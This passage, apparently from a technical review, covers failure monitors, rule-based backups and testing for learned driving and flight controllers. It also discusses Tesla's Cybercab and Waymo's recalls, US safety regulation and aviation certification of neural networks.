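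ReAP's balanced accuracy of 0.865 means that its missed-alarm and false-alarm rates add up to 27%. It scored best on a measure that combines accuracy and speed. On a weaker network, its balanced accuracy was 0.770. A monitor called FIPER reached 0.808 on that network, but its first alarm came on average about four-fifths of the way through the run. The study did not test whether any action could still have saved the runs, so it is unknown how much usable warning even ReAP's early alarms give.

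*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures from where a robot's gripper has been. It divides the space around the robot into small cubes and scores how suspicious each one is by counting the failed and successful runs that passed through it. A new run gets the score of its most suspicious cube. In tests on 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object, with four different networks, a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 70% of the time. The figure was about 66% for the best comparison method and would be 50% for guessing.

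The method scored complete recordings, so it gave no warning during a run, and its scores triggered no learned or rule-based action. Its accuracy also dropped when Kanwal and colleagues used scores from the task of picking up objects to predict failures in the task of moving one object near another. A monitor that has learned where one task fails may therefore be of little use for another.

Monitoring is harder when failures are rare. Suppose a driving network fails in one drive out of 10,000, and a monitor catches every failure but also raises a false alarm in only 1% of the other drives. It then raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

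### The cost of false alarms

Whether to act on an alarm depends on what a needless intervention costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that stops and starts its task again after an alarm. If a share p of runs fail and the monitor catches a share d of them, acting on its alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

p/(1 − p) × d × (saving from a caught failure)/(cost of a false alarm).

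Suppose one run in ten fails and the monitor catches every failure. If an early stop saves 20 seconds and a needless restart costs 100, the limit is

(0.1/0.9) × (20/100) ≈ 2.2%.

In the experiments, the limit was 2.0% to 3.3% even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. One real monitor raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, completed tasks cost more with it than with no monitor. The real monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of the 15 based on the cost calculation.

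These limits come from a machine that can stop safely and loses only time when it fails. If catching a failure prevents a crash, the benefit is much larger, and a designer can accept more false alarms. But the harm from false alarms then has to include any crashes that needless stops cause.

### Rules added to learned drivers

A rule-based program can respond to alarms or directly correct a driving network's commands. Testing the network with and without such a program gives a rough measure of what a design loses by leaving it out. The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Guan and colleagues distinguish closed-loop tests from non-reactive ones, in which the other traffic follows its recording whatever the car does.

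| Benchmark | What the car has to do | Type | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Drive 220 short routes with hazards in the CARLA simulator | Closed loop | Share of routes completed in time without a violation |
| Fail2Drive | Drive 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, with the same hazard in familiar and unfamiliar form | Closed loop | Success on each half, and the drop between them |
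| HUGSIM | Drive 436 scenarios, with images rebuilt from real drives and usually an added car | Closed loop | Score from 0 to 100 for progress, safety and comfort |
| NAVSIM | Plan four seconds of driving in each of 12,146 recorded scenes | Non-reactive | Score that falls to zero for a collision, leaving the road or going the wrong way |

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, added a rule-based backup to three end-to-end driving networks. The simulated car had no human driver. The system works in these steps:

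1. A separate perception network turns the camera images into a map of the surroundings.
2. Fixed formulas predict where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds.
3. If enough of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, a rule-based driver takes over. It also takes over if the car has stalled.
4. This driver looks for a way around obstacles and sets the speed from the distance to whatever is ahead.
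5. The network gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

The action after an alarm is thus rule-based, but both the alarm and the action depend on learned perception.

On Bench2Drive, Argus raised the success rates of the three networks from 14–17% to 33–40%. Wang and colleagues say that it prevented 64.38% of violations, but that average also includes stalling and missed stop signals. Collisions on these routes fell by 51%, from 8–11 per kilometre to 4–5. No version completed any of the 20 longer and harder routes.

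The missed-alarm rate looks low at 5.8%, and 64% of takeovers counted as necessary. A takeover counted as necessary if it came within the three seconds before a violation, so even one 0.2 seconds before a crash would count as a success. This may help explain why collisions only halved. The 64% may also be too low, because a takeover that prevented a violation would not count as necessary.

When the simulator supplied the exact surroundings, removing perception errors, missed stop signals disappeared, but the reduction in collisions rose only from 51% to 57%. The remaining collisions must therefore come mostly from late takeovers, poor predictions or the backup's own driving. Slow checks could make this worse on the road. Each took about 0.37 seconds, mostly for perception, so four in a row would take about 1.5 seconds. The backup's speed formula also uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second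 squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road.

In a test on ten routes, Argus's results depended on the alarm threshold. When one predicted hazard was enough for a takeover, Argus missed no violations, but only 30% of takeovers were necessary and the car completed 30% of the routes. When eight of the last ten checks had to agree, Argus missed half of the violations and the car completed 20% of the routes. With the chosen setting, the car completed 60%.

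*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based guard that corrects individual commands instead of taking over. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits the throttle, brakes or steering, and the guard replaces a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one. For example, the red-light rule makes the car brake if it is going too fast to stop before the line.

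They left the driving network unchanged and tested it on the unfamiliar half of Fail2Drive. The guard raised its success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%, a relative gain of 15%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with scenery from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The claim that dangerous collisions fell by "up to 53%" refers to pedestrian collisions, which fell from 19 runs out of 300 to 9. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, not from a new run, so differences in test set-up may account for part of the gain.

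Much still seems to be missing. A rule-based expert that received the exact positions of everything around it completed 95.3% of the same routes.

The guard also made the car slower. The share of routes penalized for slow driving rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. On Bench2Drive, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. In one scene, the network steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car there because no allowed command remained. The simulator recorded a timeout, but on a real road another car might have hit the stopped car.

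### Rules that rely on the network's own perception

A rule can only respond to what the perception system outputs. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tried to separate planning errors from perception errors. He kept the perception part of UniAD, one of the networks that Argus protected, and replaced its learned planner with sixteen textbook planners, which search for a path and speed by fixed rules. There was no backup system to take over.

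On HUGSIM, nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for the learned planner. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may inflate the score of a planner that steers around obstacles.

The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment could not show whether perception or planning caused the crash. Even a perfect monitor that chose the better of the two planners before every run would have left 72% of the crashes.

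The textbook planner did not help when another car steered at the test car. It relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the turn, so it avoided a position that the other car would never occupy.

Information from outside the network seems to help more. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) changes a driving network's training to penalise plans that leave the road, come too close to others or move abruptly. It also generates slight variations of the network's preferred plan, adds the network's second and third choices, and selects the safest candidate using a map and learned forecasts of the traffic. The selection criteria are fixed, but every candidate is either one of the network's own plans or a slight variation of one, so the system has no separate fallback if they are all dangerous.

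On NAVSIM, the number of plans with a score of zero fell 48%, from 653 to 340. The number of plans that left the road fell from 448 to 154, while the benchmark's collision score barely rose, from 98.2 to 98.3. Most of the improvement therefore came where the map could help. Sural and Rajkumar do not separate the effect of the new training from the effect of the selection, and NAVSIM cannot show whether the car would recover after a bad start.

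Radar helped the traffic-rule guard in a similar way. In one scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, but the radar detected a solid object and the guard intervened.

Supporters of rules point out that rules catch known dangers and that engineers can check them and trace every intervention to its cause. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues add that their guard works without retraining the network. But their results also show that the guard can brake needlessly and acts only on what the perception system detects. No list of rules covers every case. For example, a rule to always stop at red lights would be wrong when a police officer waves the car through.

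The evidence supports adding rules, especially with a separate sensor or a map, but not treating them as a complete fallback. Under the failure budget, the monitor and backup together could miss only one error in 100,000. In these tests, they prevented only about half of the collisions, which is far short of that requirement. The benchmarks concentrate on hazards, however, so the test figures do not carry over to ordinary traffic.

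### Testing the monitor and controller together

A monitor can do well in its own test and still miss the controller's errors. Suppose it detects 95% of images with fog or snow, but most of the controller's crashes are into parked trailers in clear weather. The images before those crashes look ordinary, so the monitor raises no alarm. Testers need to measure what fraction of the controller's failures the monitor misses.

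A joint stress test could go as follows:

1. Search for failures of the controller alone, then replay them with the monitor running. Record the missed alarms and the warning times.
2. Restore the state at each alarm and compare the available responses, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did. First check that a restored run without new disturbances repeats the original, or the comparison means little.
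3. Search again with the monitor and backup switched on, counting only the accidents that they fail to prevent. The search should favour scenes in which the danger is high and the monitor's estimate of it is low.
4. Inject faults that affect several parts at once, such as a dirty lens on a camera that the controller, monitor and backup all use.
5. Run long ordinary drives to measure false alarms. Include needless takeovers, the return of control, and rapid switching back and forth.

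The third step matters most when the backup is learned, because it shows whether the backup can handle the dangerous states in which it has to take over.

Testers have to repeat their tests whenever the controller or the monitor is retrained. A monitor that learned from the old controller's failures may not recognise those of the new one. As the controller improves, it also produces fewer failures for a monitor to learn from. Engineers can create more by making the simulated scenes harder, but these failures may differ from the rare ones that occur in service.

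## How are cars without manual controls tested?

When a car has no steering wheel or pedals, any monitor or backup has to be part of the car or reach it by radio. The best-known such car is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. It reached Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026).

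### What is known about the Cybercab

The Cybercab runs a version of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla also offers to drivers who must supervise it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code in this software in 2024 with a single neural network that controls the car from camera images. Some rule-based code may remain, as it does in many systems sold as end-to-end.

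| Part | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | One network drives from camera images | Whether a rule-based program checks its commands |
| Spare hardware | Tesla presented a two-chip driving computer in 2019 | What the Cybercab can still do when a computer, brake or steering motor fails |
| Remote staff | They move cars that are stuck | Whether they can stop a car that is driving dangerously |
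| People at the car | Emergency workers can move it by touchscreen | Whether this works after the driving computer fails |
| Operating conditions | Motorways, city and country roads, day and night, moderate rain, fog or snow | How Tesla tested each condition |

The last two rows come from a guide for emergency workers. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* summarises the guide, based on a report by the news site Electrek. Workers have to show identification to a camera on the car before they can use the touchscreen.

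Tesla's 2019 computer had two chips that compared their results. If the Cybercab's computer is similar, it would protect against a broken chip but not against a misread scene.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in December that remote operators currently move stranded Cybercabs, as Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026) reports. Passengers cannot steer or brake. A remote operator can help a car that has stopped, but is too slow to correct most errors at speed. If the video arrives half a second late and the operator needs 2.5 seconds to notice the danger and react, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres before the operator's command takes effect.

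### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, discloses more. Its cars have cameras, lidar and radar, and most still have a steering wheel and pedals, although passengers are not allowed to use them. Its safety reports describe backup brakes and steering, a second computer that can bring the car to a stop if the main one fails, and a separate collision-avoidance system. Remote staff can advise the car, but the car drives itself.

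Waymo has also published the outline of its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to operate. Outsiders can examine how the argument works but cannot see most of the test results behind it. They cannot tell, for example, how often the backup systems have prevented an accident, or how much those systems depend on learned perception.

### From recorded drives to driverless service

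Developers usually test a new version of the software in stages, with more at stake in each one.

| Stage | Who or what can take over | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Nobody needs to, because the software controls nothing | The consequences of the software's own errors |
| Closed-loop simulation | Usually nobody | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Test track | Usually a driver, or staff with a remote stop | Hazards that nobody thought to stage |
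| Supervised driving on public roads | A person in the car | What would have happened without that person |
| Driverless service | Any backup in the car, and remote staff | Errors that cause no crash or alarm |

Tesla can do the first stage on a huge scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a "shadow mode", in which new software processes drives from the fleet and computes what it would have done. The developer then scores its planned paths for safety and comfort. This is a good way to find scenes where the old and new versions disagree, but it is still an open-loop test.

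Simulation fills part of this gap. In a study published in 2022, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 16 fatal crashes from Arizona and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with their software, with no human to take over. The software avoided 12 of the crashes, and a model of a human driver who never looks away avoided 10. That model is a harder standard to beat than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, but 16 crashes are too few to show reliably whether the software is better than the model.

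Waymo then runs structured road trials and expands its service area in steps, with numerical targets for each, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Tesla's robotaxi pilot began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and remote staff watching. The monitor is a weaker fallback than a driver, because steering the car from the passenger seat is much harder than stopping it.

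The Austin pilot used the Model Y, which has ordinary controls. Tesla has also tested Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals. UA.News reports that these normally operate at Level 2, meaning a driver has to supervise at all times. Tesla has not published how many miles it drove in them before removing the controls. Miles in a Model Y are useful evidence about the software, but the Cybercab has a different body, so its cameras are probably in different positions and it may brake differently. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) reports that Musk also plans a Model Y without a wheel or pedals. The existing Model Y miles would be more relevant to that car.

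### What developers stop learning when the driver leaves

A safety driver prevents accidents and also produces data. Suppose that drivers take over once in 10,000 miles and that one takeover in 100 prevents a crash. A million miles then give about 100 takeovers but only one crash that would have happened without the driver. If an update makes the network twice as bad, takeovers rise to about 200, which is far more than chance would explain, while a rise from one crash to two could easily be chance.

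Once the driver is gone, the developer has to rely on crashes, complaints and the car's own records to find problems. Those records show hard braking, but they may not show that the car passed half a metre from a pedestrian the network never detected. Developers can also have people review video from the cars, and Waymo found through such field monitoring that one of its cars had passed a school bus. However, reviewers see only the clips that a person or a program has selected.

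Takeovers also provide training data. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that a driver's correction marks a mistake without anyone having to label each image. Tesla still collects corrections from its customers' supervised cars, but these are different vehicles from the ones without manual controls, and some drivers take over because they are nervous or in a hurry.

### What the safety standards require

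Four documents cover most of what engineers consider good practice for self-driving cars. US law makes none of them compulsory, and none requires a non-learned fallback.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well someone in the car could avert it. These ratings set an integrity level from A to D, the strictest. Passengers can avert almost nothing without manual controls, so more hazards get strict levels. At level D, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 10⁸ hours. A second computer with a copy of the driving network could help meet this target. The manufacturer must also define a safe state and show that the car reaches it in time after a fault.

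ISO 21448 covers the network's own errors. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers look for conditions that trigger a hazard, such as low sun on a wet road, and then improve the system or narrow its operational design domain. The third remedy, warning the driver, is unavailable in a car without one. The engineers also have to argue that the remaining unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough.

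ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to trained components. It covers how engineers specify, collect and check the training data, how they evaluate the finished model, and how they watch for changes after release. It lists monitors and redundant channels as possible measures, so a developer may choose a different measure and justify it.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the only one of the four written specifically for vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each required item or explain why it does not apply, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward topic. Once the vehicle is in service, the developer must also track indicators that would reveal a false assumption. UL 4600 sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. A developer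 without a rule-based backup could still comply, but would have to argue in writing that the car is safe without one. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and one of Tesla's critics, led the work on its first draft.

The public part of the US government's file on the Cybercab contains no such argument.

### US rules on manual controls

In most countries, a regulator approves a new model before it goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers themselves certify that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well the car protects people in a crash. They include no driving test for software, so a car could meet all of them even if its network drives into closed lanes.

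A manufacturer whose car does not comply can apply for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*, a Reuters report, describes how Amazon's Zoox tried to avoid this limit. Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which has no driving controls, complied, but withdrew the claim after an NHTSA investigation. Zoox received an exemption in July 2026.

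Tesla also certified its own car. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs. The agency will examine Tesla's technical data and how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

NHTSA followed up with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) gives the example of standard 135, which requires a foot control for the main brakes. The Cybercab has none. The agency asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them, and whether it had relied on physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis for each standard. The answers would matter for safety as well as for the law, because a braking test with a temporary pedal would measure the brakes but not the computer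 that now operates them.

Tesla replied by the deadline of 30 October. The public copy of its reply, which Rivers reported on 6 November, is a single sentence claiming that the entire file is confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can accept that claim or demand a public version of the file. As of early December, the audit was still open and NHTSA had not announced any violation.

The rules for cars without manual controls are changing, but the existing standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes the changes. On 25 June the Department of Transportation proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The public could comment until 27 July. In October, NHTSA proposed similar changes for manual light and turn signal controls and scheduled a workshop on exemptions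 for 1 and 2 December. Abraham, in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, counts eight such rule changes begun within a year.

The October proposal would also let manufacturers fit blue-green lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a member of the public who fears that other drivers would cut in front of cars with the lamps on, expecting them to give way.

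Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation of the standards allows the Cybercab. Koopman expects Tesla to rely on a "creative interpretation" that regulators may need years to challenge, while the cars keep driving. But former officials say NHTSA has lost some disputes of this kind in court. Its proposals also imply that it considers several of the old requirements pointless for cars without manual controls.

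### Crash comparisons

Waymo has the most detailed published crash record. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates on surface streets in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

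Differences this large are hard to explain by under-reported human crashes or a favourable choice of streets, so the comparison is good evidence that these cars injured fewer people than average drivers would have. It has important limits, however:

- The miles end in January 2025, and the software has changed many times since.
- They include no freeway service, which is where several of the 2026 failures happened.
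- The baseline is all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.
- At the national death rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over this distance, far too few for a comparison.

The record also reflects Waymo's whole operation, not just the software. If remote staff helped a car when its software could not handle a situation, or Waymo kept its cars off the road in a storm, the accidents this prevented make the software look safer.

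Much less is public about Tesla. The company has said that Full Self-Driving is up to 10 times safer than human drivers, but most driving with this software has had a person at the wheel, so the claim largely reflects the car and driver together. The Business Times notes that the Austin service had no fatal accident before the Cybercab's launch, which means little without the mileage. Tesla board member Kimbal Musk put the fleet at about 700 robotaxis in Austin and 1,000 in Dallas. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would need about four and a half years to cover 275 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a death to match the human record.

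Former employees who helped train the software told Reuters that it still struggled with basic manoeuvres. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says no public evidence suggests Tesla is close to driving safely in the range of conditions that a car without controls must handle. But Nebot and Berrio Perez write that early data from Austin indicated strong performance, particularly at complex junctions. They studied the pilot, when a monitor was still in the car, and give no crash rate. Tesla could settle much of this dispute by publishing its driverless miles and crashes by software version.

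### One fault in every car

In a recall report to NHTSA, the manufacturer estimates what share of the recalled vehicles has the defect. Waymo estimated 100% in both reports it filed in the spring of 2026.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and concerns flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down but drove on. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

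The car detected the flood, so it would have passed a test that only checked flood detection. A monitor for unfamiliar images might have raised an alarm, but the software already had the warning it needed and responded wrongly. The car could have stopped, probably safely, but no independent system in the car made it stop, and remote staff did not prevent the accident.

Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. These changes narrowed the operational design domain but left the driving error in place until the company could develop a final remedy.

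The next recall covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days, the clustering expected from a systematic failure.

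Waymo says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The remedy addresses both possible causes, slows the car when it might be in such a zone, and allows more help from remote staff. But making the car less likely to cross a line of cones may also make it less likely to swerve around a stopped lorry.

Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June all the cars had the new software. From 1 October to 6 November, eight cars again entered closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that on 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and that on 9 November three more entered a construction zone. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway service across the country. A new recall covers 4,488 cars. None of the 11 events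 caused a collision, so a crash comparison would not count them, but the danger to road workers is obvious.

Another November recall followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but once passing vehicles had hidden the officer and the junction looked clear, it no longer obeyed the signal. It moved off and hit a vehicle. A test would reveal this failure only if it continued after the car had stopped correctly and something then blocked the car's view of the officer.

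An update can also introduce a fault. Waymo's December 2025 recall over stopped school buses covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which was supposed to fix the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether it had, because most of the violations it knew of came after that release, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

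Waymo could restrict its cars within hours because it owns all of them. Tesla has begun to take orders from private buyers, and Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that the software to free a stuck private car was still unfinished on 3 December. These cars will work only inside Tesla's service areas, so Tesla could probably restrict them just as quickly. But if a restriction left an owner's street outside the permitted area, the owner could not drive the car home, because it has no pedals or steering wheel.

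## How are learned aircraft controllers tested?

Waymo and Tesla can tell a car with a suspected fault to pull over, but an aircraft with one has to keep flying until it lands, and landing is one of the hardest things its controller does.

Some aircraft cannot even fly level without constant correction. The designers of fighters such as the F-16 and the Gripen made them unstable in pitch, partly for agility, so a small movement of the nose grows unless a computer counters it at once. If the deviation doubles every T seconds, then after t seconds without control it is

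starting deviation × 2^(t/T).

Suppose that the deviation doubles every T = 0.25 seconds and a gust pushes the nose up by half a degree. Without control, the deviation is about 0.7 degrees after a tenth of a second and 8 degrees after one second. After two seconds the formula gives 128 degrees, but the aircraft would be out of control well before then. A computer restart that a car might survive on an empty road would therefore destroy this aircraft.

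### How conventional fly-by-wire earns trust

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 keeps a mechanical backup for the rudder and tailplane trim. The A380 has a separate electrical backup instead, so no cable or rod connects the pilots to the control surfaces.

Dissimilar computers protect against a flaw in one type of chip. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, and each contains processors from three manufacturers. Boeing wrote the main program once and compiled it with a different compiler for each type of processor, so the design guards against chip and compiler faults but not against a mistake in the program. Airbus went further on the A320 by using two types of computer with separately written programs. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can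 still share mistakes, so manufacturers also need evidence that each program is correct.

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a standard for aircraft software. The work it requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B hazardous, level C major and level D minor. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

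At the strict levels, engineers trace every requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and every line back to a requirement. One requirement might be that the program pushes the nose down if the wing is close to stalling and the aircraft is airborne. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests have run.

| Coverage rule | Levels | Fewest tests for this rule |
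|---|---|---|
| Every line has run | A, B, C | 1: both conditions true |
| The decision has come out both ways | A, B | 2: add a case where the nose is not pushed down |
| Each condition has changed the outcome by itself | A | 3: both true, only the first true, only the second true |

If the tests leave a line unused, the engineers have found a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

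The method does not catch everything. Two Gripens crashed, in 1989 and 1993, after the pilot's corrections and the response of the conventional flight control system amplified each other. Redundant channels could not have prevented the crashes because they all ran the same control laws.

### Which steps fail for a trained network

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the certification steps that don't work for machine learning systems. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to get such systems approved.

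Tracing fails because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line of code that pushes the nose down near a stall, but in a network that behaviour depends on thousands of weights that also affect everything else the controller does. The written requirements may also be incomplete, since part of the intended behaviour exists only as examples in the training data.

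Structural coverage becomes trivial to achieve with a neural network. A short piece of code runs the whole network by repeating the same steps for each neuron, multiplying its inputs by weights, adding them up and passing on the result. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. If an engineer replaced every weight with a random number, the coverage would still be 100%, although the aircraft would be unflyable.

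A code review also cannot find errors that arise in training, because these can occur in a network whose code has no bugs. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of such errors: the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right behaviour, the training data are only a sample of what the aircraft will meet, and the training procedure may settle on weights that are not the best available.

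DO-178C remains useful for showing that the code that runs the network multiplies the right numbers in the right order and finishes on time. But engineers usually train the network on powerful workstations and then convert it for a small aircraft computer, often with less precise numbers. They have to show that the converted network still behaves like the one they tested.

### Learned controllers in flight

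Nearly every learned controller that has flown had a pilot, a conventional control program or both to protect it.

| Aircraft | What the learned part did | What could take over |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's F-15 | Adjusted control commands and kept learning in flight | The pilot and the conventional control program |
| X-62A | Chose manoeuvres in close combat | Safety pilots and conventional flight control |
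| Gripen E | Chose manoeuvres in long-range combat | A safety pilot and conventional flight control |
| Swift racing drone | Set the thrust and the rates of rotation | A conventional program that could steady the drone but not steer it round the course |
| Delft racing drone | Set the motor commands | At most a switch that cut the motors |

NASA's project came closest to a learned flight controller in a crewed aircraft. In its first phase, networks identified how the aircraft responded to its controls, but according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the flights did not make full use of the results. In the second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, a conventional program calculated the control movements needed to produce the desired motion, and a network corrected it during flight.

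The engineers simulated structural damage and failed control surfaces, and used pilots' ratings and measured performance to compare flights with and without the network. The network clearly improved pitch control with structural damage. With failed control surfaces, the results ranged from a slightly better pitch response to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections keep a rolling motion going instead of damping it. Testers can find this problem only with a pilot in the loop, or a very good model of one. Because the network kept learning, the engineers could never test on the ground the exact network that would later fly.

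The agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, were trained in simulators with reinforcement learning. In 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated contest. Flights in the real aircraft began in December 2022. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally had the X-62A and a crewed F-16 fly at each other nose to nose. DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the programme, reported 21 flights by September 2023. It said that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during a dogfight, but did not say who won the dogfights.

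Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 13% of flights under the rule for clean records. But the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights. They could work at that pace because a pilot could take over, and it would be very hard to do so while complying with DO-178C.

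Saab and the defence company Helsing flew a learned agent called Centaur on a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The last flight was against a real Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distance and at one point cut off Centaur's information from a command centre. Saab said the agent carried out complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but published no failure rates. On both fighters, the learned agent decided where to fly, while conventional software kept the unstable aircraft under control. The trials therefore provide evidence about tactics, but little about whether a network could stabilise the aircraft.

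Tests of small drones have gone further because a crash costs little. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a system that learned to race in a simulator they had corrected with data from real flights. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. Human pilots can often keep flying after a collision if the drone still works, but the team had not trained Swift to do this. For a controller without a fallback, such recovery matters more than lap times.

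A team from Delft University of Technology removed another layer by having a network send commands straight to the motors. Its drone beat human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a learned flight controller with no fallback. Cutting the motors would protect spectators, but the drone would fall. Races also reward flying at the drone's limits for about a minute, so crash rates in races are a poor guide to long, careful flights.

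### Learning assurance

EASA's answer to the failed steps is learning assurance: planned, systematic work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it adds a set of learning steps to the usual cycle of design and verification. In outline, engineers:

1. define the operational design domain and what the network has to achieve in it,
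2. collect data, check the labels and show that the data cover the domain,
3. train the network and freeze it,
4. measure its performance on separate data and put a number on how much worse it might do in service,
5. convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it,
6. test it as part of the whole system.

The fourth step replaces some of what coverage used to provide, but it is much weaker at low failure rates. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images, the rule of three implies that it could still misread up to 3 images in a million. At ten images a second, that would be about one misread image every nine hours. One misread image may be harmless, and engineers can check whether the aircraft tolerates it.

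*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the network. For example, an aircraft's documents might state that it can land in a 25-knot crosswind. Someone then has to decide which gusts, runway slopes and landing weights the training data must combine with that wind, and how many examples of each are enough.

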